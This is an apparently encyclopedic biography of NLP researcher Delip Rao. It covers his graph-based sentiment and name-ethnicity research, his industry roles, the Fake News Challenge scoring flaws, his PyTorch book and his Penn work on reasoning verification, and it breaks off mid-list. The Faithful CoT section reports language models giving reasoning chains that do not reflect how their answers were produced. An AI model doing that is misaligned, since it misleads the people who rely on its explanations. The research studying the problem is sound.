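# Delip Rao: natural language processing researcher, author and AI commentator

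## Graduate training and early research, 2007 to 2011

Delip Rao is a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science concerned with analysing, translating or producing human language by computer. Rao did graduate work at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore from 2006 to 2011, with two summer internships at Google. Rao then worked at Twitter (2011 to 2013) and Amazon (2014), and founded the consultancy Joostware at the end of 2014. Rao co-wrote *Natural Language Processing with PyTorch* (O'Reilly, 2019), a book on building language software with neural networks. Rao has done research at the University of Pennsylvania since 2022 and also comments on AI on X and Substack.

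### Degrees and affiliations

Most public information about Rao's education comes from Rao. The self-written OfficeHours profile *Delip Rao* lists a bachelor's degree in engineering (1998 to 2002), a master's in computer science (2004 to 2006) and a second master's in computer science from Johns Hopkins (2006 to 2008). The entry for the first master's names no university, but the profile's work history places Rao at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras in those years, with a thesis titled "Learning from Heterogenous Knowledge Sources". The profile also lists a Johns Hopkins PhD in machine learning and NLP from 2006 to 2011, marked "ABD" (all but dissertation), meaning that Rao did not complete the doctorate.

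Other pages confirm that Rao was at Johns Hopkins, but not the degrees. Several of Rao's papers from 2008 to 2011 carry the address of the Johns Hopkins computer science department. The page *Delip Rao*, from the ebiquity research group at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, lists Rao's affiliation as the Human Language Technology Center of Excellence, a research centre at Johns Hopkins. Rao dates that job from August 2006 to October 2011. David Yarowsky, of the same computer science department, co-wrote at least seven of Rao's papers from these years.

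UC Santa Cruz's *NLP Faculty* lists Rao as a visiting professor in its NLP programme. The programme's master's degree was still new in July 2020, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Adwait Ratnaparkhi appointed executive director of Natural Language Processing program* (2020), so this teaching post came well after Rao's graduate years at Johns Hopkins.

### Why labels were the bottleneck

Before neural networks became dominant in the 2010s, a typical NLP system was a statistical classifier. A researcher chose which features of a text to count, such as particular words or word endings. People labelled thousands of examples with the right answer, and the program learned from them how much weight to give each feature. It had almost no other information about the language, so each new task or language meant paying people to label more examples.

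A lexicon of positive and negative words helps a good deal with sentiment analysis, the task of telling favourable text from unfavourable. English had one in the General Inquirer, a dictionary compiled by hand in the 1960s that marks 1,915 words as positive and 2,291 as negative. Anyone who wanted the same for Hindi had to repeat that work.

Semi-supervised learning gets around this by training on a few labelled examples together with many unlabelled ones. The unlabelled examples help only if they are tied to the labelled ones in some way. Much of Rao's early work ties them together with a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). WordNet, a database that connects English words by relations such as synonymy, provided a ready-made graph of words.

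In *Affinity Measures based on the Graph Laplacian* (2008), Rao, Yarowsky and Callison-Burch compared ways to measure how close two words are in such a graph. They showed that the length of the shortest path can be misleading. In WordNet, "moon" is as far from "satellite" as from "religious leader" (because of Sun Myung Moon) by this measure, although many more paths connect it to "satellite". A random walk, which moves from node to node by chance, takes those extra paths into account. The best measure they found was commute time, the average number of steps a random walk needs to get from one word to the other and back.

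They tested the measures by ranking 30 pairs of words by similarity and comparing the ranking with human judgements. Shortest paths had a rank correlation of 0.275, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A measure using PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, scored 0.393, and commute time scored 0.520. Commute time improved to 0.542 when they dropped the least significant fifth of the graph's mathematical components as noise. Thirty pairs make a small test, but PageRank scored lower than commute time even with its main setting tuned on those same pairs. Chris Callison-Burch, then also at Johns Hopkins, later worked with Rao again at Pennsylvania.

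### Label propagation, step by step

In *Semi-Supervised Polarity Lexicon Induction*, Rao and Ravichandran (2009) used label propagation to determine whether words are positive or negative. This semi-supervised method, which Xiaojin Zhu and Zoubin Ghahramani described in 2002, spreads known labels across a graph of linked items until the values settle. Rao did the work as a summer intern at Google, probably in 2007, since OfficeHours lists multilingual sentiment research for that summer.

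Each word becomes a node, and an edge joins two words if one is a synonym of the other. Every edge has a weight w for the strength of the relation. A few words, the seeds, have known labels: +1 for positive and −1 for negative. The method then looks for values y that make neighbours agree as far as possible, which means minimising

E = ½ Σ wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ)²

over all edges. Setting the derivative with respect to yᵢ to zero gives the update formula:

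yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ yⱼ / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ

The program sets each word's value to the weighted average of its neighbours' values, resets the seeds to their known values (a step called clamping) and repeats until the values stop changing.

In an invented graph of five words, "good" is a positive seed and "bad" a negative one. Edges of weight 1 connect "good" with "nice", "good" with "fair", "nice" with "fair", "fair" with "mediocre", and "mediocre" with "bad". The three unlabelled words start at 0.

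| Round | nice | fair | mediocre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.44 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.44 | −0.28 |
| Settled | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

In round 1, "fair" takes the average of "good", "nice" and "mediocre", which is (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.33. Once the values stop changing, it is (1 + 0.75 − 0.25) / 3 = 0.50. "Nice" and "fair" end up positive, while "mediocre" is only weakly negative because one of its two neighbours is positive.

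Rao and Ravichandran's program stores a probability for each label instead of a single number. Every unlabelled word starts with an extra label, "DEFAULT". A word in a part of the graph with no seeds keeps this label, so the program leaves it unclassified, whereas other methods would assign it a label without evidence.

For English, they took the 2,962 General Inquirer entries that also occur in WordNet, used half as seeds and tested on the rest. One competing method, by Soo-Min Kim and Eduard Hovy, repeatedly gives synonyms of a known word the same polarity and antonyms the opposite one. Another, minimum cut, splits the graph in two by removing the edges with the smallest total weight. The results below list precision first, the percentage of assigned labels that are right, and then recall, which in this experiment amounts to the percentage of test words that get any label.

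| Method | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Hovy | 92.6 / 21.4 | 87.9 / 38.3 | 93.0 / 31.7 |
| Minimum cut | 68.3 / 100 | 72.3 / 100 | 73.8 / 100 |
| Label propagation, synonyms only | 82.6 / 58.6 | 81.0 / 85.9 | 84.8 / 64.0 |
| Label propagation, synonyms and hypernyms | 83.9 / 99.6 | 85.5 / 100 | none |

With synonyms alone, label propagation was more precise than minimum cut but left about two in five nouns unlabeled. The synonym graph has many gaps. For example, no path connects "compliment" to "laud". Rao and Ravichandran closed many of these gaps by adding hypernyms, which are broader terms, so that both words connected through "praise". Nearly every noun then got a label, and precision rose slightly.

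They concluded that label propagation improves significantly on minimum cut. Their results for nouns and verbs support this, but they report minimum cut only on the synonym graph, so part of the gain may come from the added hypernym edges rather than the algorithm. For adjectives, which have no hypernyms in WordNet, minimum cut had the higher F1 score (a combination of precision and recall), at 84.9 against 73.0. Label propagation clearly beat the Kim and Hovy method with as few as ten seeds, which is the more telling result for semi-supervised learning.

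The method also needed few resources to work in other languages. Two native speakers labelled 489 Hindi adjectives, half of which served as seeds, and label propagation on the Hindi WordNet reached an F1 of 93.0. The French WordNet was too expensive, so Rao and Ravichandran used the free thesaurus from the OpenOffice word processor with 316 labelled adjectives and reached an F1 of 82.5. They attributed the lower French score partly to the thesaurus and partly to the labels, because agreement between annotators was 0.55 for French and 0.7 for Hindi, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

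### Graphs too large for one machine

A graph of adjectives fits in a computer's memory, but a graph with millions of nodes may not, and one standard method needs a table whose size grows with the square of the number of nodes. In *Ranking and Semi-supervised Classification on Large Scale Graphs Using Map-Reduce*, Rao and Yarowsky (2009) avoided this problem by using the fact that a program needs only a word's neighbours to update it. The program can store each node with its neighbours' current labels and send different parts of the graph to different machines, which is the kind of job that Google's MapReduce framework handles. To keep the seeds fixed, they attached to each one a dummy node that always holds the right label.

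On a cluster of four machines, each with one gigabyte of memory, running time grew at most linearly with the size of the graph, and speed rose in proportion to the number of processors. Each process needed a constant amount of memory. These results are good evidence for the design, although the cluster was very small. Rao and Yarowsky also proved that, with the right weight on the dummy edges, their algorithm becomes PageRank. With that weight, both scored 0.39 on the word-similarity task.

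The MapReduce paper is best read as a result about scale, because its accuracy figures for word polarity are less trustworthy. Its F1 scores of 58.53 for nouns, 83.40 for verbs and 72.95 for adjectives exactly match the synonym-only scores in the paper with Ravichandran, yet that experiment used half the words as seeds and this one supposedly used 20 per cent. The noun score also repeats an apparent error in the earlier paper, where the precision and recall give an F1 of 68.53.

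### Which John Smith?

Alongside his work on graphs, Rao worked on telling apart people with the same name in web search snippets. The earliest paper on the *Delip Rao* page of NLPExplorer, an index of NLP publications, is a 2007 entry with Nikesh Garera and Yarowsky for a shared competition on this problem. Their method was unsupervised, meaning that it used no labelled examples.

The research centre took this further with entity linking, which matches a name in a text to the right entry in a database or finds that no entry exists. *HLTCOE Approaches to Knowledge Base Population at TAC 2009* (Dredze, Gerber and colleagues, 2009) describes a team's submission to a public evaluation. The team included Rao and Yarowsky. Their entity linker, a learned classifier with many kinds of features, performed well. They reported that their system for slot filling, which extracts facts about an entity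 from text, was ineffective.

A year later, *Entity Disambiguation for Knowledge Base Population*, by McNamee, Rao and colleagues, described a system that handled several million database entries on modest hardware. It was right up to 95 per cent of the time on names from news reports and 80 per cent on a deliberately difficult public test set. The lower figure is probably the better guide to its accuracy on ambiguous names.

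When there is no database to link to, a program must work out which mentions across many documents refer to the same person. The usual approach compared every mention with every other, which takes about 500 billion comparisons for a million mentions and requires all the documents at the start. In *Streaming Cross Document Entity Coreference Resolution* (2010), Rao, McNamee and Dredze processed mentions as they arrived, using the spelling of the name and the words around it. They reported scaling to at least ten times as much data as earlier methods. The ACL Anthology, the field's archive of papers, also lists a 2009 paper by Rao and Balakrishnan Varadarajan on transliteration, the conversion of names from one script to another.

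### Guessing who people are

In the last papers of the period, Rao used the same tools to study the people who wrote the text. He, Yarowsky and colleagues trained classifiers to infer a Twitter user's gender, age, regional origin and political orientation from the language of the user's posts. They presented this work, *Classifying latent user attributes in twitter*, at a workshop in Toronto in October 2010.

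In *Typed Graph Models for Semi-Supervised Learning of Name Ethnicity*, Rao and Yarowsky (2011) tried to infer ethnicity from only a first and last name. They chose Nigeria, which has more than 250 ethnic groups, and collected 1,980 names from baby-name and diaspora websites, keeping four groups: Yoruba, Igbo, Efik Ibibio and Benin Edo. They also crawled Facebook for Nigerian users. Their graph connects each full name to its parts and to the letter sequences inside it, so a surname absent from the training data, such as "Adeosun", can still be labelled Yoruba through its ending, "osun". Each kind of edge has its own weight, which the program chose by trying up to 256 combinations.

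The full model was right 78.6 per cent of the time with labels from the name dictionary alone and 80.1 per cent with some Facebook labels added. Naive Bayes, a much simpler standard classifier, reached 75.1 and 77.2 per cent, so the graph added about three percentage points. Guessing in proportion to group size gave 42.6 per cent. The gain of over 30 per cent that Rao and Yarowsky advertise is relative to their weakest graph, which used only whole first and last names.

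Later researchers found that such inference needs even less labelled data. *Using county demographics to infer attributes of Twitter users* (2014) describes a model trained on the demographics of US counties and the tweets sent from them, with no individually labelled users. Its reported accuracy on race was 80 per cent. In *Inferring latent attributes of Twitter users with label regularization*, Ardehaly and Culotta (2015) combined census figures, trends in baby names and typical accounts for each group. On three of four tasks, they came within 2 per cent of a fully supervised classifier.

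Accuracy of 80 per cent may be good enough for estimating how far a sample of Twitter users differs from the population, the purpose given in the 2014 paper, because a researcher can correct for a known error rate. A decision about one person, however, would rest on a wrong answer one time in five. Rao and Yarowsky also had uses of this second kind in mind. Their introduction mentions targeted advertising and "gathering intelligence for business and government research". They do not discuss consent or misuse, though the people whose Facebook profiles they crawled had not volunteered their ethnicity for such purposes.

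## Industry work, Joostware and the PyTorch book, to 2022

### From Google to Alexa

Rao's first industry jobs were summer research internships. At IBM India in 2005, Rao worked on learning rules for information extraction, and during a second summer at Google, in 2009, on paraphrasing in more than 30 languages. A speaker biography for an MIT Technology Review conference and Rao's own summary on OfficeHours both describe Rao as a former research scientist at Google, but the dated work history below that summary lists only two internships at Google. The dates for Rao's later jobs also come from that work history.

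| Dates | Organisation | Role |
|---|---|---|
| October 2011 to April 2013 | Twitter | Research scientist |
| April to July 2013 | Glassdoor | Lead software engineer |
| January to December 2014 | Amazon | Research scientist |
| December 2014 to January 2019 | Joostware | Founder |
| November 2016 to August 2020 | Fake News Challenge | Co-founder and organiser |
| May 2017 to May 2018 | R7 Speech Sciences | Founder and chief executive |
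| January 2019 to August 2020 | AI Foundation | Vice president of research |
| From October 2020 | Page Street Labs | Founder and researcher |
| Undated | Allen Institute for AI | Entrepreneur in residence |

At Twitter, Rao worked on finding and telling apart names, which Rao had also worked on at Johns Hopkins, and on spam, phishing and impersonation. A 2019 O'Reilly conference biography calls Rao the first machine learning researcher on Twitter's antispam team, but speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, so this is probably Rao's own claim. Rao spent a few months at Glassdoor, a site for job listings and company reviews, working on search and ranking. At Amazon, Rao worked on language understanding for the Echo, the loudspeaker that runs the voice assistant Alexa. Amazon unveiled the Echo in November 2014, which fits the biographies' description of Rao as an early Alexa researcher.

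### Joostware

Joostware, based in San Francisco, sold research consulting. According to an older author biography on the e-book service Everand, Rao helped leaders at "Fortune 500 and other companies" understand what AI would mean for their organisations, then turned their product ideas into plans for building them. OfficeHours describes the smaller clients as well-funded start-ups and lists the firm's fields as machine learning, NLP, computer vision and deep learning. Neither page names a corporate client or describes a finished project, which is normal in consulting but leaves outsiders no way to judge the work.

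Rao also did technical due diligence for venture capital firms, including, according to the profile, Andreessen Horowitz and Bloomberg Beta. Before an investor funds a start-up, a specialist doing this work checks whether its technology does what the founders claim. For one year, Rao also ran R7 Speech Sciences alongside Joostware. R7 aimed to extract useful information from spoken conversations.

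### Why the Fake News Challenge settled for stance detection

The best-documented project of the Joostware years was a public contest that Rao organised with Dean Pomerleau, an entrepreneur and adjunct professor at Carnegie Mellon University, after the 2016 US election. It grew out of a bet that Pomerleau made with other machine learning researchers, though accounts of the bet differ. Fortis (2017) reports in *The Fake News Challenge Puts AI to the Test* that Pomerleau bet that nobody could build a program that flags fake news. But in The Register's *Roses are red, violets are blue, fake-news-detecting AI is fake news, too* (2017), Pomerleau recalls thinking that it would be trivial to adapt spam-detection methods to the task.

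In the first version of the contest, entrants had to build a program that would take the web address of a news story and label the story true or false, with a confidence score. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher then at the University of California, San Diego, criticised this plan in a blog post. After talking to journalists and other researchers, Pomerleau and Rao concluded that automatic truth labelling was "virtually impossible" with the AI of the time. Rao told The Register that such a program would need a very subtle understanding of the world.

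The organisers also described practical obstacles in The Register's *Humanity needs you... to build an AI bot that can finger rotten headlines* (2017). Few labelled examples of real and fake stories existed, and copyright covered almost all of them. The examples varied so much in form that a program could not easily learn from them. Any collection of truth labels would also attract accusations of bias.

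So the organisers chose a smaller task, stance detection, which means deciding whether a text agrees with, disagrees with, discusses or is unrelated to a given claim. A fact-checker could then get the relevant articles sorted by stance. Pomerleau and Rao also suggested using stance to roughly label claims as true or false. If several trustworthy outlets ran stories that disagreed with a claim, a program could provisionally mark it false and pass it to a person to investigate. That step requires knowing which outlets are trustworthy, which the contest did not address.

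*A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task* (Hanselowski, PVS and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the four labels with the headline "Hundreds of Palestinians flee floods in Gaza as Israel opens dams".

| Label | Content of the article |
|---|---|
| Agree | Hundreds of people left their homes after Israel opened dams |
| Discuss | Palestinian officials blame the opening of dams; Israel denies it |
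| Disagree | Israel rejects the allegation and says that southern Israel has no dams |
| Unrelated | Apple customers complain about "Hairgate" |

The "discuss" and "disagree" articles both contain the allegation and the denial, and differ mainly in which comes first.

The data came from Emergent, a journalism project that tracked rumours. It covered 300 claims with 5 to 20 articles each, and every article had a headline that summed up its stance. The organisers paired articles with headlines about the same claim to get the three related labels, and with random headlines about other claims to get "unrelated". They used 200 claims for training and kept 100 for the final test, so that no topic occurred in both. Teams could look up Emergent's public labels, so the organisers also wrote 266 new pairs. According to the dataset site Hugging Face, there are 49,972 training pairs, of which 73.1 per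 cent are unrelated, 17.8 per cent discuss, 7.4 per cent agree and 1.7 per cent disagree.

### The score and the winners

The organisers weighted the score because a program that labelled every pair "unrelated" would be right almost three times in four. A program earned 0.25 points for correctly sorting a pair as related or unrelated and, if the pair was related, another 0.75 for choosing the right label from the other three.

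Riedel, Augenstein and colleagues (2017), in *A simple but tough-to-beat baseline for the Fake News Challenge stance detection*, published a full breakdown for their own entry, from University College London (UCL). The test had 18,349 unrelated and 7,064 related pairs, so a perfect program would earn 18,349 × 0.25 + 7,064 × 1 = 11,651.25 points. The UCL program earned the following:

| Outcome | Pairs | Points each | Total |
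|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, answered correctly | 17,963 | 0.25 | 4,490.75 |
| Related, right label | 4,517 | 1 | 4,517.00 |
| Related, wrong label among the three | 2,055 | 0.25 | 513.75 |
| Related and unrelated confused | 878 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 25,413 | | 9,521.50 |

The third-place score was 9,521.50 out of 11,651.25, or 81.72 per cent. The Register reported 206 registered teams in February 2017, but only 50 took part.

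A team from Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence arm, won with 82.02 per cent. Baird (2017) explains in *Talos Targets Disinformation with Fake News Challenge Victory* that the team averaged two models. One was a neural network that read the headline and the article as sequences of words. The other was a collection of decision trees that used measures of overlap, such as the number of words the two texts shared. Team Athene from the Technical University of Darmstadt came second with 81.97 per cent, using a vote among five neural networks. The UCL entry was far simpler, with one small network that received word counts for the headline and the article and a single measure of their similarity. The organisers' baseline program scored 75.20 per cent.

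### What the score concealed

The UCL team saw at once that their result was less impressive than it looked. Their program correctly labelled only 44 per cent of the "agree" pairs and 46 of the 697 "disagree" pairs, the labels that matter most to a fact-checker. It had mostly learned to separate related from unrelated pairs and then to answer "discuss", the most common of the related labels. If it had answered "discuss" for every pair it classified as related, it would still have finished in the top ten with 79.7 per cent, two percentage points below its actual score.

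Hanselowski and colleagues criticised the metric in more detail a year later, after rerunning the three leading systems. They calculated that a program that perfectly separated related from unrelated, then always answered "discuss", would score 83.3 per cent and beat the winner. They proposed macro-averaged F1 instead, which is the plain average of the F1 scores for the four labels, so the rare "disagree" counts as much as "unrelated".

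| System | Contest score | Macro-averaged F1 | F1 for "disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talos | 0.820 | 0.582 | 0.035 |
| Athene | 0.820 | 0.604 | 0.151 |
| UCL | 0.817 | 0.583 | 0.114 |
| Perfect separation, then always "discuss" | 0.833 | 0.444 | 0 |
| Human raters | 0.859 | 0.754 | 0.667 |

The new measure ranks Athene first, but four of the paper's seven authors had built Athene, which is a reason to be careful with the new ranking. Anyone can still confirm the flaw in the old score from the UCL team's figures.

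The labels themselves were part of the difficulty. Five people labelled 200 of the pairs for Hanselowski and colleagues, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.686. When the researchers left out the unrelated pairs, agreement fell to 0.218. The programs also relied heavily on individual words. They tended to answer "discuss" when the text contained "reports" or "allegedly", and they missed disagreement expressed without a word such as "hoax".

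Later systems did much better on the same data. The results table in HyperAI's *Fake News Detection on FNC-1* lists a 2021 system with a contest score of 90.73 per cent and a figure of 63.41 for "disagree", compared with 6.60 for the UCL entry. Researchers could therefore make progress on the contest's task, although its score was a poor way to compare their systems.

### Audio, video and the AI Foundation

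Rao did not expect software alone to solve the problem of fake news. In the interview with Fortis, he compared it to the "Nigerian prince" email scams, which mail providers learned to filter and users learned to ignore. Rao and Pomerleau hoped to follow the first contest with others, perhaps on multimedia content, because fact-checkers deal with recordings as well as text.

In a project called Who Said What, Joostware planned to label television news clips from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, by speaker and subject, so that journalists could check whether someone had really said the words in a circulating quotation. In June 2017 the project was one of 20 chosen from more than 800 ideas for funding from the Knight Prototype Fund (Knight Foundation, *20 projects will address the spread of misinformation through Knight Prototype Fund*, 2017). The $50,000 grant covered only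 part of the cost. Rao said in Journalism.co.uk's *Who Said What tool brings artificial intelligence to fact checking audio* that Joostware would also use the tool commercially and hoped to keep it free or cheap for journalists.

In the same interview Rao said, "We have never taken a position that we can automate fact-checking". This seems to conflict with the first version of the Fake News Challenge. According to The Register, Rao and Pomerleau had initially expected the winning software to find baseless claims with no human involved.

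In January 2019 Rao moved to the AI Foundation. Rob Meadows and Lars Buttler had founded it in 2017 as part business and part nonprofit, according to VentureBeat's *The AI Foundation raises $17 million to create digital AI-powered personas*. Its products included Digital Deepak, an app in which an interactive AI persona gives guidance on wellbeing and leads meditations. Rao managed research on generating speech, video and text for conversations with such personas, and on detecting synthetic media.

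Better detection of fake images can help to produce better fakes. A generative adversarial network (GAN), a leading method for making fake images at the time, consists of two neural networks trained against each other. One produces fakes, the other is trained to distinguish them from real examples, and each improves in response to the other. Rao discussed the role of GANs in both generation and detection in a podcast interview, TWIML AI's *Fighting Fake News and Deep Fakes with Machine Learning with Delip Rao* (2019).

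The foundation's detector was Reality Defender, which VentureBeat's *AI Foundation raises $10 million to launch products that benefit humanity* describes as a combination of machine learning and human moderation. For the 2020 US election, the AI Foundation offered to examine suspicious videos for campaigns, news organisations and social media platforms. It would report manipulation without judging intent. Rao's contribution to the detector is uncertain. Reality Defender's *Gaurav Bharaj*, a profile of one of the company's co-founders, gives Bharaj the same former title as Rao at the foundation, vice president of research.

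Rao also spoke about the subject in public, including as one of two panel speakers at the workshop behind the National Academies' *Deep Fakes* (2019). *Deepfakes, Audiofakes, and the Future of Media* (Rao, 2020), the programme entry for a talk planned for March 2020, describes the danger that people may mistake fakes for real recordings and may also become unable to prove that a real recording is real.

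Rao left the foundation in August 2020 and started Page Street Labs two months later. He also started a newsletter on AI that year. His role as an entrepreneur in residence at the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle research institute founded by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, is less clear. An entrepreneur in residence usually works on ideas for a new company with an organisation's support, and the institute has a start-up incubator, the subject of GeekWire's *Inside the AI2 Incubator*. However, OfficeHours does not connect Rao's post with the incubator or a particular venture.

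### *Natural Language Processing with PyTorch*

O'Reilly published Rao's PyTorch book, written with Brian McMahan, in February 2019, a month after Rao joined the AI Foundation. PyTorch is a free Python library for building neural networks. It stores data in tensors, which are arrays of numbers, and records each calculation it performs on them. It can use that record to calculate how a small change to each of a network's weights would change the network's error.

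Rao and McMahan wrote *Natural Language Processing with PyTorch* (2019) for newcomers to NLP and deep learning. They leave out most of the mathematics because they consider it a distraction for beginners, and use complete code examples instead, so readers still need to know how to program. They also taught the material in two-day courses at O'Reilly conferences in 2019. The course page, *Natural Language Processing (NLP) with PyTorch*, lists a working knowledge of Python, matrix multiplication and simple derivatives as a prerequisite.

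The book starts with the perceptron, the simplest neural network, and uses it to classify restaurant reviews as positive or negative. It then covers networks with several layers, followed by embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that related words get similar lists. Three chapters on sequences come next, and the last shows how to build a program that translates between languages.

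One example returns in several chapters. The task is to predict a person's nationality from a surname, and Rao and McMahan first solve it with a multilayer perceptron. The program turns the surname into numbers, in the simplest case by marking which letters occur in it. The network multiplies these numbers by its weights, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies again to get one score for each nationality. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training then compares the result with the right answer through the cross-entropy loss:

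L = −log p(correct nationality)

The loss is 1.39 if the network gives the correct nationality a probability of 0.25, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. PyTorch calculates how each weight affects the loss, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this many times over the whole set of surnames.

Marking which letters occur throws away their order, so "Moran" and "Roman" look the same. The second solution in the book is a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the name and can learn to respond to short sequences such as "ski". The third, in a later chapter, is a recurrent network, which reads one character at a time and keeps a running summary h of what it has read so far:

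hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

Here xₜ is the current character in numerical form, hₜ₋₁ is the previous summary, and training sets the values of W, U and b. The network computes a score for each nationality from the summary after the last character. The next chapter covers the reverse task, training a network to generate surnames letter by letter, first without specifying a nationality and then for a chosen one. In Rao's 2011 work on Nigerian names, the researchers had to build letter sequences into the graph, whereas the networks in the book learn in training which sequences matter.

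The book's weak point today is its coverage of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The table of contents has no section on transformers, but it has one on attention, the mechanism at their core, which sets how much weight each part of the input gets at each step. The book adds attention to a recurrent translation model, while a transformer has no recurrence and processes all the words of a text in parallel.

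The book is still useful to beginners because it explains tensors, loss functions, embeddings and training loops, all of which transformers depend on. But it is not a guide to building software with present-day language models. The code is also old. Rao and McMahan wrote it for PyTorch 0.4 and expected it to run on version 1.0. The code repository was last updated in March 2023 and had 26 open issues. About 2,000 GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked, it.

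Rao calls the book "the first book ever to use PyTorch" in a funding appeal on the code-sharing site GitHub, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *delip*. The claim is doubtful, because Packt published Vishnu Subramanian's *Deep Learning with PyTorch* in February 2018, a year earlier. In the same appeal, Rao regrets choosing a traditional publisher, which Rao believes put the book out of reach for many readers.

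In the appeal, Rao asked for sponsors, from $5, for a new course called "Natural Language Processing using Transformers", which would fill the gap in the book and be free for everyone. He wrote that having sponsors would give him the accountability he needed to finish it. By June 2025, eleven sponsors had signed up and nine of them had stopped paying. Rao's page still described the course as a work in progress, and the only work it featured was the code for the 2019 book.

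## Research at the University of Pennsylvania since 2022

### Return to academic research

The ACL Anthology lists no papers by Rao between 2011 and 2023, and Rao spent most of those years in industry. Chris Callison-Burch, now a professor at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), co-wrote all four of Rao's papers listed there from 2023 on, as well as Rao's 2008 paper on word graphs.

The *People* page of Penn NLP, the university's language research group, lists Rao among the PhD students but gives no start date. The listing fits with OfficeHours, where Rao marks the Johns Hopkins doctorate as unfinished. The earliest paper that places Rao at Penn is *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023). They posted the first version in January 2023, so Rao probably joined the work in 2022, but neither the page nor the paper confirms that year.

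Several of the later papers had funding from SciFy, a programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. According to the university, Callison-Burch leads Penn's SciFy group, which uses language models to verify scientific claims.

### When the written reasoning did not produce the answer

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. LLMs often answer hard questions more accurately if they first write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning chain or chain of thought.

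A model's answer doesn't have to follow from its chain of thought, though a reader may take the chain as an explanation of the answer. Lyu and colleagues show a case in which a model reasons through a school maths problem and then answers "0", which appears nowhere in its reasoning. They call a chain faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer, and plausible if it looks convincing to people. A plausible but unfaithful chain can lead people to trust a biased system, such as one that predicts reoffending.

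Their method, Faithful CoT, has two stages. An LLM first translates the question into smaller questions and a program, after seeing a handful of worked examples (few-shot learning). A solver, which is ordinary software with no LLM in it, then runs the program. For a car park with 3 cars where 2 more arrive, the translation looks roughly like this:

| Smaller question | Basis | Program |
|---|---|---|
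| How many cars are there at first? | The question | start = 3 |
| How many cars arrive? | The question | arrive = 2 |
| How many cars are there now? | The first two answers | total = start + arrive |

The solver here is the Python interpreter, which calculates 5. Other tasks need other solvers. For a story in which Dorothy is Gabrielle's daughter and Vincent is Dorothy's son, the LLM writes down those two relations, and a small program applies the rule that a daughter's son is a grandson.

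The researchers tested the method on ten datasets with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. It beat ordinary reasoning chains on nine of them. These are some of the scores, in per cent of answers correct:

| Dataset | Task | Ordinary chain | Faithful CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School maths | 63.3 | 72.3 |
| SayCan | Plans for a kitchen robot | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| Date Understanding | Working out dates | 59.9 | 81.6 |
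| CLUTRR | Family relations | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| StrategyQA | General knowledge in several steps | 72.5 | 63.0 |

The solver accounts for much of the gain. When the researchers had the LLM work out the answer itself from the same kind of chain, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 50.8 points. On StrategyQA, 29 per cent of the errors they examined were in the syntax of Datalog, a logic language that Codex had probably seen little of in training. The advantage on GSM8K shrank to two points, 80.0 against 78.0, when each method generated 40 chains and took the most common answer. OpenAI withdrew Codex in March 2023, so most other researchers could no longer repeat these tests.

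Faithfulness is guaranteed only in the second stage, where the program produces the answer. How the LLM got from the question to the program stays hidden, and *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a project page from Penn's ASSET Center for trustworthy AI, describes this as the remaining challenge. If the LLM misreads the question, the result is a faithful chain and a wrong answer. A model can also reach the right answer through a bad chain. One correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's conquests after stating that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

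At about the same time, two other groups also had LLMs write Python programs, though they wanted accuracy more than explanation. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, groups Faithful CoT with other methods that translate a question and pass the result to a solver. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), small translation errors can severely damage the results of all such methods. One response, described in *SymDiag* (2026), is to make two independent translations and flag the steps where they conflict, though this would miss an error that both share. Newer reasoning models still write chains in ordinary language, and researchers are still measuring how faithful those chains are, as in *Lie to Me* (2026).

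Rao was the fifth of eight authors on Faithful CoT, and the first three shared equal credit, so Rao's part in it was probably limited. Rao was second author, after Ajay Patel, on the other 2023 paper, *Learning Interpretable Style Embeddings via Prompting LLMs*. Most neural networks that represent writing style turn a text into numbers that people can't interpret, which is a problem for anyone who has to justify attributing the text to a particular author. The researchers had an LLM describe the style of many texts and used the descriptions to train LISA, a model that represents style as 768 numbers with readable meanings. LISA matched or beat existing methods on a standard test of style. All the methods, including LISA, did badly on a harder version in which a text with similar style has to be chosen over one with similar content.

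### How ARES checks a chain

Faithful CoT does not help with a chain in ordinary language, because there is no program to run. Someone has to check the steps, and one false step can make the later ones look sound. In *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, You, Xue and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a problem that gives x/(3x − 7) = 2/5:

1. x/(3x − 7) = 3/5. (The model has copied the fraction wrongly.)
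2. So 5x = 9x − 20. (The last number should be 21, even with the wrong fraction.)
3. So x = 5. (This follows from step 2, but the right answer is 14.)

An LLM that checks a whole chain of reasoning at once may approve a wrong step because it follows from the one before. Checking each step against the original problem alone can avoid this, but the checker may then reject a good step that depends on earlier good steps.

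The paper's method, ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability), keeps only the earlier steps that have passed. It uses an entailment model, here an LLM, which estimates the probability that a set of premises establishes a claim. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start with the facts of the problem as premises.
2. Ask the entailment model how probable the next step is, given the current premises, and record the number.
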